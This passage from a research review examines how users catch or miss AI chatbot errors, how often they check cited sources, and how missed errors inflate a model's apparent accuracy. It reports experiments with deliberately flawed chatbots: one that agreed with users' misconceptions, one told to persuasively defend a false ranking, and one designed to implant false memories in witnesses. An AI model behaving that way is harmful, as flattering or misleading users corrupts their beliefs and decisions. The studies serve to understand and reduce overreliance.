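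Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested people with little prior knowledge. They gave 111 medical students who had not yet started their main clinical rotations 25 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The researchers randomly assigned a third of the students to see no explanation, a third to see correct AI-generated explanations and a third to see plausible but wrong ones.

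In *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy*, Solan (2026) reports that students without explanations got 21% right, about what guessing among five options would give. Those with correct explanations got 23%, and those with wrong explanations got 9%. Both kinds of explanation raised average confidence from 1.4 to about 1.9 on a three-point scale. Students who saw wrong explanations were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

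Students chose the option that the wrong explanation supported in about 64% of their answers when they saw that explanation, compared with about 20% when they saw no explanation. The wrong answers were therefore not misconceptions that the students already held.

But correct explanations raised accuracy by only two points, although students who couldn't judge an explanation should have followed correct ones about as readily as wrong ones. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, suggest that fluent, ready-made answers can keep learners from thinking actively, but that doesn't explain why students followed the wrong explanations so often. Perhaps the correct explanations pointed less clearly to a particular option. Teng and colleagues conclude that falsehoods harm these students more than correct guidance helps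 them, but the difference may come from how the researchers wrote the two sets of explanations.

The trial included no experienced doctors, so it can't show how much knowledge would have helped. But its results fit Li and colleagues' finding that statistics learners who knew less lost more marks because of a chatbot's errors.

### When the chatbot shares the user's mistake

Someone with a misconception may get no warning if the chatbot agrees with it. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025) studied this kind of excessive agreement, called sycophancy, with 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student tried to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, one with a chatbot that endorsed their mistaken ideas and the other with a chatbot that tended to correct them. The researchers varied how much the chatbots agreed with the students rather than how much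 they praised them.

Before and after using each chatbot, students rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The correcting chatbot moved their wrong beliefs towards the truth, while the agreeable one left them about the same. Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one, and the 5% was not reliably different from no improvement.

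Students who knew more about the subject were no more likely to notice the sycophancy, though 24 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. The students rated the two chatbots as about equally helpful and reliable. When the researchers asked what differences they had noticed, 12 of the 24 said none, five mentioned things such as formatting or tone, and only seven described anything related to agreement. The paper's figure of 71% who missed the sycophancy therefore includes the five who noticed other differences.

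One student believed that a program with only six input features couldn't be overfitting, which means fitting its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. The chatbot correctly said that it was. The student dismissed the advice and later rated the chatbot less reliable because of it. This case belongs in the bottom right cell of the table about Canberra, where the user doubts a correct answer.

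The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary chatbots reinforce misconceptions, because the researchers instructed one of their chatbots to agree and encouraged students to begin with their own hypotheses. Someone who asks "When did parliament move to Canberra?" gives a chatbot less to agree with than someone who asks "Parliament moved in 1913, didn't it?"

### Knowledge that people don't use

People can also accept a wrong answer even when they know the right one. In experiments by Lisa Fazio and colleagues, students read statements, some of them false, such as the claim that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. They later rated old and new statements for truth, and a separate test showed which facts they knew. Repetition made false statements seem truer even to students who knew the correct fact. Fazio and colleagues suggest that people often judge a statement by how easily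 they process it, and search their memory only if the statement is hard to process.

A chatbot that repeats the date 1913 in an answer, a timeline and a summary might also make that date more believable. But someone can find a statement slightly more believable and still reject it.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) provides more direct evidence. In the study, 46 physicians answered questions with and without a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% without it to 82.6% with it. But when a physician had been right alone and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time. The rate was 35% when the wrong advice came with a supporting citation and 92% when it didn't. Some of the physicians' first answers may have been guesses, so those who switched weren't always ignoring something they knew.

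The same study found that physicians who had answered incorrectly on their own kept their answer 35.7% of the time after receiving correct advice. If keeping an answer counts as rejecting the advice, d′, which measures how well physicians told good advice from bad, is about 0.7. Physicians' knowledge helped them make this distinction, but less than one might expect from people who had just given the right answer themselves.

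An AI's omissions may be harder still to notice, because there is no statement to conflict with what the user knows. Sánchez's review describes a study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. On cases where the AI had missed a cancer, their median detection rate was 71% reading alone and 39% with the AI. They had the skill to find many of these cancers, but apparently used it less when the AI did not flag them. The study was small and included more AI errors than readers would normally see.

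Asking people for their own answer first may help them use what they know. In the dermatology study, Xu and colleagues found that both lay people and physicians did worse with wrong advice if they saw it before forming their own judgment.

### Knowledge of AI and confidence in oneself

People can know a subject well without knowing where chatbots tend to fail, and vice versa. A quiz writer who knows that a chatbot's information can be out of date may check its answer about who the prime minister is, even if she has no particular belief about it. Knowing where chatbots tend to fail gives people a reason to doubt answers that don't conflict with anything they believe.

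There is little evidence of how much prior knowledge of AI helps users catch its errors. Qazi and colleagues tested only physicians who had taken a course on judging AI output, so their trial can't measure the course's effect. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, the sycophantic chatbot did less harm to the beliefs of students who used chatbots often, but this difference is barely distinguishable from chance, and frequent users were no better at noticing the sycophancy. Frequent use may teach people how chatbots fail or just make them comfortable with chatbots.

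In a study by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 249 people answered logic questions with AI advice. Those who overestimated their own performance tended to rely too little on the advice, and their main problem was rejecting correct answers. A tutorial helped them judge their performance and rely on the AI more appropriately, but it may have made reliance worse among people who had underestimated themselves.

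*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes earlier research in which experienced radiologists more often ignored correct AI advice, especially if it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices more often followed wrong advice. Experts may therefore reject more wrong answers because they know more, or just because they are more likely to reject any answer.

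People who know little may also be unable to tell how little they know. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, a study of doctors diagnosing skin conditions without AI, suggests that judging whether a diagnosis is right takes the same knowledge as making it. If so, people's ratings of their own knowledge will be least accurate among those who know least.

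### What to measure before the task

| | Measure | Poor substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge | Answers to questions on the facts or skills that the errors involve | Job title, years of experience or a self-rating |
| Knowledge of how AI fails | Predictions of which sample questions the model will get wrong, compared with its actual results | Hours of use, or having attended a course |
| Confidence in oneself | Participants' estimate of their score on the knowledge questions, minus their actual score | A general question about how confident they feel |

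Questions about prior knowledge should test the specific facts the chatbot gets wrong. A general test of Australian history wouldn't show whether the quiz writer knows when parliament moved. But asking her for the date just before the chatbot gives it would draw her attention to it and might make her more vigilant than usual. Researchers can ask a few days earlier and mix the relevant questions with many others. Asking afterwards avoids alerting participants, but by then the chatbot may have changed what they believe.

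Besides offering a "don't know" option, researchers should record participants' wrong answers instead of only counting the right ones. Someone who answers "1913" and someone who answers "don't know" both score zero, but only the first shares the chatbot's mistake. The scale from −100 to 100 that Bo and colleagues used also distinguishes a firm misconception from a vague impression. Researchers can then calculate detection and false alarm rates separately for facts that participants knew, had no belief about or had wrong. Because most people know some of the facts and not others, researchers can also compare each person's results across these categories, so differences in diligence between people can't explain the result.

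To measure participants' knowledge of AI, researchers must score their predictions of the chatbot's errors against the version used in the study. A participant who suspects invented references but trusts recent statistics may understand the chatbots of 2023 well, but not the one being tested. Researchers should collect these predictions several days before the task too, because asking people about a chatbot's failures just before they use it also warns them.

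Researchers should measure confidence separately from knowledge. *Invisible Saboteurs* measured machine-learning knowledge with a Brier score, which depends on both whether people's answers are right and how confident they are in them. Someone with a poor score may know little or may be overconfident, so the score can't show which of the two affects error detection. Researchers should also measure confidence before participants see any AI answers, because both correct and incorrect explanations raised it in Teng and colleagues' trial.

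Knowledgeable people may also be more careful or more interested, so even good measurements don't prove that knowledge causes people to catch errors. To test whether knowledge itself helps, researchers can teach each participant a random half of the relevant facts a few days beforehand. If participants catch more errors about the facts they learned, and don't reject more right answers about them, the knowledge must have helped.

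### When self-rated expertise stands in for knowledge

In Bo, Zhuang and colleagues' *Who's the Leader?* (2025), eight novices used ChatGPT to repair a faulty machine-learning program. The quality of their finished programs had a correlation of 0.93 with their scores on a five-question knowledge quiz, but did not correlate with their self-reported experience. The study was tiny and did not measure how many errors people caught. Still, self-reported experience alone would have suggested that knowledge made no difference.

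Even a larger study can miss the effect of knowledge if it relies on participants to say whether they are experts. Suppose 50 of 100 participants know the subject and catch 70% of errors, while the other 50 don't and catch 30%. If 30 of the first group and 20 of the second call themselves experts, the self-described experts will catch 54% of errors and everyone else 46%. The measured difference is then eight percentage points instead of 40, and a study of ordinary size could easily miss it.

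Self-ratings can also make prior knowledge appear to improve detection when it doesn't. If people who call themselves experts are more likely to reject any AI answer, right or wrong, their confidence would look like knowledge in a study that reported only their detection rate.

Researchers have used self-rated expertise even when studying specialists. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* tested whether dermatologists' gains from AI explanations were related to how expert they considered themselves in examining skin under magnification. The study wasn't about error detection, but a analysis of missed errors that used the same measure would be unable to separate a dermatologist's skill from their opinion of it.

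Dusunceli Atman and colleagues checked residents' answers about their breast-imaging rotation against training records, which are a better measure of prior knowledge than self-ratings. But the records show only that a resident completed the rotation. Two residents with the same record may differ in whether they know the fact that would expose the AI's mistake, and asking them a few questions beforehand would show who knows it.

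## Whether users can check an answer, and whether they do

Someone who knows nothing about a subject can still catch a confident error by checking the answer. She needs access to a source that has the right answer, and she has to decide to consult it. She then has to find the relevant passage, understand it and drop the wrong answer. The quiz writer can find the year parliament moved to Canberra with a short search, but she may not search or may misread what she finds. Li and colleagues' statistics learners had access to a textbook and search engines and still reported only about 15% of the chatbot's errors, so lack of access can't have been their main problem.

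### When checking pays

Checking takes time, so it isn't always worth doing. Let $p$ be the chance that the answer is wrong, $s$ the chance that a check reveals the error if there is one, $L$ the loss from acting on a wrong answer and $c$ the cost of the check. A user who doesn't check expects to lose $pL$. One who checks pays $c$, and still loses $L$ if the answer is wrong and the check misses it, so she expects to lose $p(1-s)L + c$. Checking is the better choice if

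$$p \times s \times L > c$$

Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot whether she can change her flight without a fee, and acting on a wrong answer would cost her $200. The chatbot has a 10% chance of being wrong. Reading the fare conditions would reveal an error 60% of the time and take a few minutes, which she values at $5. The expected gain from checking is 0.10 × 0.6 × $200 = $12, which is more than $5, so she should check. But if she believes the chatbot is wrong only 2% of the time, she expects to gain only $2.40 and doesn't check. She will check only if she puts the chance of error above $5 / (0.6 × $200), or about 4%.

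If the chatbot is wrong only 2% of the time, she is right not to check. If the true figure is 10%, skipping the check costs her $7 on average. When a wrong answer sounds confident, she has no reason to raise her estimate of $p$ for it. Designers can lower $c$ by putting the fare conditions beside the answer, and linking to the exact paragraph instead of the airline's home page raises $s$ as well.

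The rule assumes that a check never does harm, but the traveller might misread the fare conditions and reject a correct answer. If she rejects 5% of correct answers this way and loses $100 each time, the expected harm is 0.9 × 0.05 × $100 = $4.50. The gain falls to $7.50, which is still more than $5. If she rejected 10% of correct answers, the gain would fall to $3 and checking would no longer be worthwhile.

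### How often people open cited sources

People rarely open the sources cited in Google's AI answers. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. About 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview, a summary with links at the top of the page. People clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. The difference in clicks on ordinary results remained after the researchers adjusted for the wording of the searches and each person's habits, but only a randomised experiment could show that the summaries caused it.

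The 1% figure may miss some clicks. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* counted only the first three links in each summary, and it collected those links by re-running the searches in April, by which time some summaries may have changed. The figure is also a poor measure of checking, because someone who opens an ordinary search result may be checking the summary, and many searches are about things too unimportant to check.

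Readers opened cited sources more often on a newspaper's website. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 37,561 readers who searched the *Washington Post* site in October and November 2024. Some saw only the usual results, and others also saw an AI answer that cited up to five articles. The share of searches that led to a click on a cited article was 14 percentage points higher with AI answers. But people who search a newspaper's archive usually want to read articles, and Lee and colleagues point out that readers may click for more detail as well as to check the answer.

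Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) recorded even higher rates in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In their online experiment, participants opened a source for 26% of the answers that came with links. In an earlier study, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud on a video call with a researcher, and they checked sources in 64% of the cases where ChatGPT provided them. People who know that a researcher is watching probably check more than they would alone, so rates from supervised sessions aren't a good basis for predicting how often customers will check.

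Surveys can't replace logs either. Search Engine Journal's *What AI Overview Click Data Reveals About Consumer Search Behavior* reports a market-research survey in which half of daily AI search users said they click through to a cited source. Someone who clicks through once a month could truthfully say this, so the result doesn't show how often users open sources.

### What sources and explanations change

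Kim and colleagues tested in an online experiment whether links help people reject wrong answers. They gave 308 American adults eight yes-or-no or two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a made-up AI model called Theta, and half the answers were wrong. The researchers also varied whether an answer had an explanation (a paragraph of supporting detail) and whether it had three links to real web pages. They let participants open the links but told them not to do their own searches.

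| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −0.3 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.2 |
| Links | 73% | 68% | 0.2 |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% | 0.1 |

In calculating d′, a participant's choice of the other answer counts as a rejection. Two of the values are negative because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answer often sounded more plausible. Explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Links made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but this only moved them from slightly worse than chance to slightly better.

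Blanchard and colleagues suggest that links make an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to judge. But links can also reassure people. When wrong answers had no explanation, adding links raised participants' average confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link, and 45 opened at least one every time they could. Not checking may have been reasonable under the checking rule, because everyone received the same $3.75 and a mistake had little consequence for them. Participants checked right and wrong answers at similar rates, opening a source for 27% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones.

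Even participants who opened a source for a wrong answer rejected that answer only 37% of the time, although the linked pages were relevant and mostly accurate. Those who had links but didn't open them rejected 24%. If opening a source caused the whole difference, it led participants to reject an extra 13 of every 100 wrong answers. With $s$ at 0.13, the traveller's expected gain from checking would be $2.60, less than the $5 it costs her. But participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more diligent or found the question harder. In the think-aloud study, participants checked sources in 11 cases where ChatGPT was wrong, and ended up with the right answer in 7. That rate is close to the 60% in the traveller's example, but the sample is very small.

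Users can catch some errors from the answer and its explanation alone. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share just under half. Participants were less likely to accept wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but they still accepted them 70% of the time, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. The result comes from only three questions. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether people would also reject a right answer because of a slip in its explanation.

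### When people have to look at search results

An experiment that requires people to check answers can measure whether checking works, separately from whether people choose to check. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 560 American adults rate the accuracy of nine AI answers from 1 to 5. A third of the answers were correct, a third contained a minor error and a third contained a major one. One group saw only the answers. A second group also saw screenshots of the top three Google results for each question. The third group had to run a search, using either a query the researchers had pre-filled or their own version of it, and upload a screenshot of the results.

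| Average accuracy rating | No search results | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor errors | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major errors | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Supplied search results and people's own searches lowered the ratings of wrong answers by about the same amount, but only people's own searches also raised the ratings of correct answers. The gap in ratings between correct answers and those with minor errors was 0.32 points without results, 0.62 with supplied results and 0.74 with people's own searches. The two sets of results were equally relevant and equally likely to contain the right answer, so their quality doesn't explain the different effect on correct answers. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people may be suspicious when an AI supplies evidence for its own claims.

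About 91% of the search results contained a correct answer, yet people who had searched gave answers with minor errors an average rating of 3.42, on the accurate side of the midpoint. Many of them evidently didn't catch the error even with the right answer on the screen, perhaps because catching a small error requires comparing two texts closely. The experiment doesn't give a detection rate, because a participant who lowers a rating from 4 to 3 may have found the error or may just feel less sure.

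Search results also lowered people's overall rating of the AI model, from 3.55 without results to about 3.3 with either kind. A company that judges an assistant by user satisfaction could therefore conclude that showing search results was a mistake, even though the results helped people recognise errors.

### Behaviour that goes with overreliance

Users leave traces when they check an answer, such as a new browser tab or a corrected sentence, and also when they don't check. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 participants as they worked with a model based on GPT-4. The participants ranked items for surviving on the moon and in the desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed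 the model to make plausible errors. For example, the article stated that sneezing flushes out particulates, and the model changed this to cells.

For the article and the trip, Liu and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of planted errors left in the finished work. For the survival items, they compared each person's rankings with and without the model. They then used software to group similar stretches of behaviour lasting 10 to 60 seconds, and looked for groups in which overreliance was unusually high or low.

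| | Higher overreliance | Lower overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the trip | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | Pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
| Summarising the article | Moved quickly to prominent parts of the page and pasted long passages | Changed particular words and sentences |
| Ranking survival items | Went back to the model's answer for each item | Read the model's answer, then ranked the items on their own |

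People with lower overreliance also tended to read the task text before they started. Liu and colleagues describe heavy overreliers as skipping it, though their evidence is only that this early reading never appeared in the logs of the groups with high overreliance.

Part of the link between pasting and overreliance comes from how the researchers counted errors. They divided the number of errors left in a person's work by the number planted, which was 11 for the article and 20 for the trip. Someone who pasted whole paragraphs copied more errors than someone who wrote a three-line itinerary, even if neither noticed any. A better measure would count only errors in the material the person used, and would also count the correct statements they removed.

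The 15-minute limit on each task and the instruction to use the model probably also encouraged pasting. Some patterns came from very few people. For example, only seven kept going back to the model's ranking. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have too little data to predict overreliance from behaviour. A product team could use these patterns to decide which sessions to examine, but not to label users as careless, because pasting a whole paragraph is sensible if the paragraph is right and the user has read it.

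### How checks fail

A cited page can exist and cover the right subject without supporting the claim. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier audit of AI search engines that found many unsupported statements and inaccurate citations. If the chatbot links its claim about 1913 to a history of Canberra, the quiz writer has to look for a sentence about when parliament moved, not just a mention of 1913. A lawyer can detect an invented case because a search for it finds nothing, but a user who opens a real page on a related subject gets no such warning.

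Irrelevant citations are easier to detect. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, researchers attached random citations to some answers. People who checked these citations trusted the answers no more than answers without citations. People who checked citations also reported less trust in general, but they may have checked because they already had doubts.

Answers with more citations take longer to check. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines, which cited on average between 7 and 15 sources per answer. At two minutes a source, reading them all would take about 15 to 30 minutes. Most people who check will open one or two, which may not be the ones cited for the sentence that is wrong.

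Search results can also repeat the error. Nahar and colleagues cite 2024 research by Kevin Aslett and others, which found that searching online to evaluate false news can make people more likely to believe it. Participants in Nahar's experiment nearly always had a correct answer among their results, so the experiment shows what searching can do in favourable conditions.

Agreement between two pages is weak evidence if one copied the other or both relied on the same mistaken source. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites an audit in which a text detector classed about 16% of the sources cited by four AI search engines as AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, and an AI-written page may be accurate, but a user who opens one may be checking one model's answer against another's. Ordinary search results offer some different sources. In another audit the paper cites, nearly 30% of the websites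 cited in Google's AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of results. But for a figure such as small-boat arrivals, the official statistics are a better check than ten websites that quote one another.

Asking the same model again is the easiest check and usually one of the worst. In Kim and colleagues' think-aloud study, participants answered questions with ChatGPT, then tried again with follow-up prompts, such as asking it why its answer might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. One reason they gave for being more confident was that ChatGPT had repeated itself.

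A chatbot repeating its answer is weak evidence that the answer is right, because a model that is wrong once will often be wrong in the same way again. Deutsch and Oca chose their physics errors for that reason. Suppose a chatbot has a 10% chance of being wrong, and repeats its wrong answers 90% of the time and its right ones 98% of the time. Getting the same answer twice lowers the chance of an error from 10% to about 9%. Agreement from an independent source that would agree with a right answer 98% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time lowers it from 10% to about 0.6%.

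If a chatbot changes its answer when questioned, the user learns that one of the two answers is wrong, but not which one. It may also defend the error persuasively. Nine of Liu and colleagues' participants doubted the survival ranking and questioned the model that had given it, but ended up accepting its answer. One wrote that it "convinced me". The researchers had told the model to defend its false ranking, so an ordinary chatbot might have backed down more often.

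### Measuring access, decisions and success separately

| | What to record | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Whether a tester can find the right answer from what the user has, and how long it takes | Counting links |
| Decision to check | Sources opened, searches and calculations, for right and wrong answers alike | Asking people whether they usually check |
| Success | How much more often people reject wrong answers when the researchers make them check | Comparing people who chose to check with people who didn't |

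One experiment can measure both how often people choose to check and how well checking works. Researchers randomly assign some participants to use the assistant as they like, some to check every answer, and some to work without any means of checking. The first group shows how often people check. Comparing the other two shows how many more errors people catch when they check, and how many more right answers they wrongly reject. People who have to check may put in less effort than those who choose to, so the comparison may somewhat underestimate how well checking works.

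Suppose 25% of users check an answer and a check exposes 60% of errors, so checking catches 15% of all errors. Getting half of users to check would raise that to 30%, while improving checks so that they expose 90% of errors would raise it only to 22.5%. In another product, 80% of users might check but expose only 15% of errors, so checking catches 12%. Getting everyone to check would raise that only to 15%. If links to the exact passage helped users who check expose 60% of errors, checking would catch 48%.

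## What missed errors do to later decisions and later reliance

An error that a user misses can do harm long after the chat ends. If the quiz writer prints 1913 as the year Australia's parliament moved to Canberra, teams that correctly answer 1927 lose a point, and she may reuse the question next year. She also believes the chatbot was right, which gives her another reason to trust its next answer. Experiments show that people carry an AI's errors into later work. There is less evidence that missed errors raise later trust, and part of the argument that they do relies on arithmetic.

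### How errors accumulate in a decision

Many decisions depend on several answers. Suppose one depends on ten, 5% of the model's answers are wrong and users catch 40% of the errors. Each answer then has a 0.05 × 0.6 = 3% chance of being a missed error, and the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.97^{10} \approx 26\%$$

With 30 answers, the chance is 60%. If users caught 80% of errors instead of 40%, the chance with ten answers would fall to about 10%. Halving the model's error rate instead would reduce it to 14%.

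The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but ten answers that draw on the same outdated page will tend to be right or wrong together. In the extreme case, all ten would be wrong in 5% of decisions and none in the rest, so at most 5% of decisions would contain a missed error. Those decisions would be worse, though, because their errors would be consistent with one another.

A missed error doesn't always change the decision. If one in five missed errors would change it, the chance of a changed decision is about 6%, not 26%. A team can estimate that fraction by putting known errors into a finished analysis, one at a time, and counting how often the recommendation changes.

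### Errors that people repeat without the AI

People can keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with a simple task presented as medical diagnosis. Participants decided whether a patient had an invented disease by judging whether a picture of tissue had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI labelled each picture positive or negative. It was right about every picture except those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, which it always got wrong.

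The table shows how often people misclassified those pictures in two experiments with about 200 people each.

| Order of work | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| With the AI, then without it | 35% | 18% |
| Without the AI throughout | 6% | 5% |
| With the AI, then without it (other experiment) | 37% | 33% |
| Without the AI, then with it (other experiment) | 7% | 37% |

The results from the groups without the AI show that the task was easy. Yet when people who had used the AI later worked alone, they made at least three times as many of its mistakes as those groups did. Practising without the AI first did not visibly protect people from its mistakes once it was switched on.

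Vicente and Matute offer two explanations: participants may have learned the AI's faulty rule, or they may have stopped examining the pictures closely and needed time to start again. Their figures fit the first explanation better. If participants had only been looking carelessly, they should also have made mistakes on pictures with 60% dark cells, which are just as close to an even split, but people who had used the AI misclassified only 1% or 2% of those. They also tended to follow the AI's faulty rule on pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer.

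Not all of these errors were missed. In the experiment with the 18% figure, 58% of those who had used the AI said they had noticed mistakes in its labels, as did 81% of participants in the other experiment. Some people evidently knew the AI could make mistakes but didn't work out which labels were wrong, or followed labels they doubted.

Vicente and Matute (2026) found the effect again in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. People who had used the AI without any warning later misclassified 24% of the critical pictures on their own, compared with 6% for people who had never had its help. However, the second group had read a warning about AI errors. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether an array of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer 33% of the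 time when the AI disagreed, and their judgments became more biased.

In these experiments, the AI repeated one systematic error many times, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a single wrong date. They are more relevant to faulty methods. For example, someone who learns Gemini's faulty way of counting small-boat arrivals will include the extra day whenever she does the sum herself.

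### Memories and corrections

A chatbot can also change what people remember seeing. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) describes simulated witness interviews that included misleading questions about a robbery. A chatbot built on a language model produced false memories in 36.4% of responses, compared with 26.8% for a chatbot that followed a script and 21.6% for a written survey. A week later, the figure for the language model was about the same, at 36.8%.

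The researchers designed the chatbot to mislead, and it kept pressing false details, such as a robber's tattoo, when people said they were unsure. An ordinary assistant that makes occasional errors would probably do less harm. The experiment still shows that a false detail can persist for a week without anyone repeating it.

Correcting an error later may not fully undo its effects. In a 1994 experiment without AI, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned flammable materials in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the flammable materials to explain the fire. They did so less when the correction came with another explanation for the fire. A chatbot correcting its answer about Canberra would therefore do better to explain that the city got its name in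 1913 and parliament moved there in 1927 than to say only that the date was wrong.

### When learners get wrong feedback

In a 2025 trial reported in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to one of four groups for 12 maths problems. Three groups received feedback from a language model, with errors in none, half or all of it, and the fourth received no feedback. Learners whose feedback was always wrong improved significantly between a test before each lesson and the same test afterwards, as did those whose feedback was always right. Both groups improved more than learners with no feedback.

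Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners who got only wrong feedback noticed the errors and thought harder about the problems. Those learners did spend longer on the task and report more confusion, and learners generally rated feedback as less accurate when it contained more errors. The published summary reports no significant gain for learners whose feedback was wrong half the time. Perhaps people soon learn to disregard a tutor that is always wrong, but have to judge each comment from one that is right half the time. This is a guess, because the summary does not directly compare the two groups' gains. The summary is also inconsistent about whether learners found wrong feedback more or less useful.

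Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that statistics learners whose chatbot made errors had much lower practice scores and seldom reported the errors. Together, the two studies fit the idea that errors do the most harm when nobody notices them, but their tasks and measures differed too much to prove it.

Real feedback is much more accurate than the feedback in Steinbach and colleagues' flawed conditions. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examined 2,389 comments that GPT-4 gave 70 students on a mock statistics exam. Although the model had the correct solutions, about 7% of its comments contained something wrong or misleading. The average student received about 34 comments, two or three of them faulty. A current model would probably do better than GPT-4. But rarer errors give students less reason to become suspicious, so a trial with errors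 in half or all of the feedback can't show how students would cope with two or three in a whole exam.

### How missed errors make a model look better

A user has no answer key. Unless somebody tells her otherwise, she can judge a chatbot's record only by counting the answers that seemed wrong to her. Let $a$ be the model's true accuracy, $d$ her detection rate and $f$ her false alarm rate. Of all the answers she reads, a share $(1-a)d$ are wrong and she catches them, and a share $af$ are right but she takes them for errors. She counts everything else as correct, so the model's apparent accuracy is

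$$A = 1 - \left[(1-a)d + af\right]$$

Suppose the quiz writer is a keen musician. The chatbot answers 85% of music questions correctly, and she catches 80% of its errors. It answers only 70% of Australian history questions correctly, and she catches 15% of its errors there.

| | Music | Australian history |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 85% | 70% |
| Apparent accuracy if she never rejects a right answer | 88% | 95.5% |
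| Apparent accuracy if she rejects 10% of right answers | 79.5% | 88.5% |
| Apparent accuracy if she rejects no right answers and half of the missed errors later come to light | 86.5% | 83% |

The chatbot makes twice as many errors about history as about music, but the user notices fewer than half as many history errors as music errors. She never mistakes a correct answer for an error, and she doesn't later learn about the errors she missed. If she bases her trust on the errors she notices, she will trust the chatbot more on history, where it makes more errors.

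Individual users will also differ by luck. After 20 answers about history, the quiz writer has a 40% chance of having noticed no errors, compared with about 8% after 20 answers about music.

We can rearrange the formula to show how much a user's impression depends on the model's true accuracy:

$$A = 1 - d + a(d-f)$$

If true accuracy rises by ten percentage points, apparent accuracy rises by only $10 \times (d-f)$ points, where $d$ is the share of wrong answers that users reject and $f$ is the share of right answers they reject. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, students who were confident in their own answers resisted 43% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones, so a ten-point improvement would look like less than three points to people like them. Deutsch and Oca's engineering students rejected 92% of wrong solutions and 21% of right ones, so the same improvement would look like about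 seven points to them.

If a user can't tell right answers from wrong ones at all, $d=f$ and the model's accuracy drops out of the formula. If she rejects 15% of answers, the model seems 85% accurate to her whether it is right half the time or always. A company could replace its model with a much worse one, and she couldn't tell from the answers alone.

### False alarms and late feedback

The gap between apparent and true accuracy is

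$$A - a = (1-a)(1-d) - af$$

The gap between how accurate a model seems and how accurate it is equals the share of answers that are missed errors minus the share that are false alarms (right answers that users reject). A model therefore seems better than it is only if missed errors outnumber false alarms. For very accurate models, false alarms may outnumber missed errors. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time and its users catch 44% of errors and reject 10% of right answers, the rates for the experts in Dong and colleagues' study. The model will seem about 89% accurate to them. Users like these would rely on it too little, and further improvements would barely change how accurate it seems.

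Later feedback can correct the quiz writer's impression of which subject the chatbot handles better. If she raises no false alarms, the chatbot looks equally accurate on both subjects when a third of the errors she missed come to light, and it correctly looks worse on history when more than a third do. But the errors have to come to light about equally often in each subject. If half of the missed music errors surface because her quiz teams know music, but only a tenth of the missed history errors do, the chatbot still seems more accurate on history (93%) than on music (86.5%).

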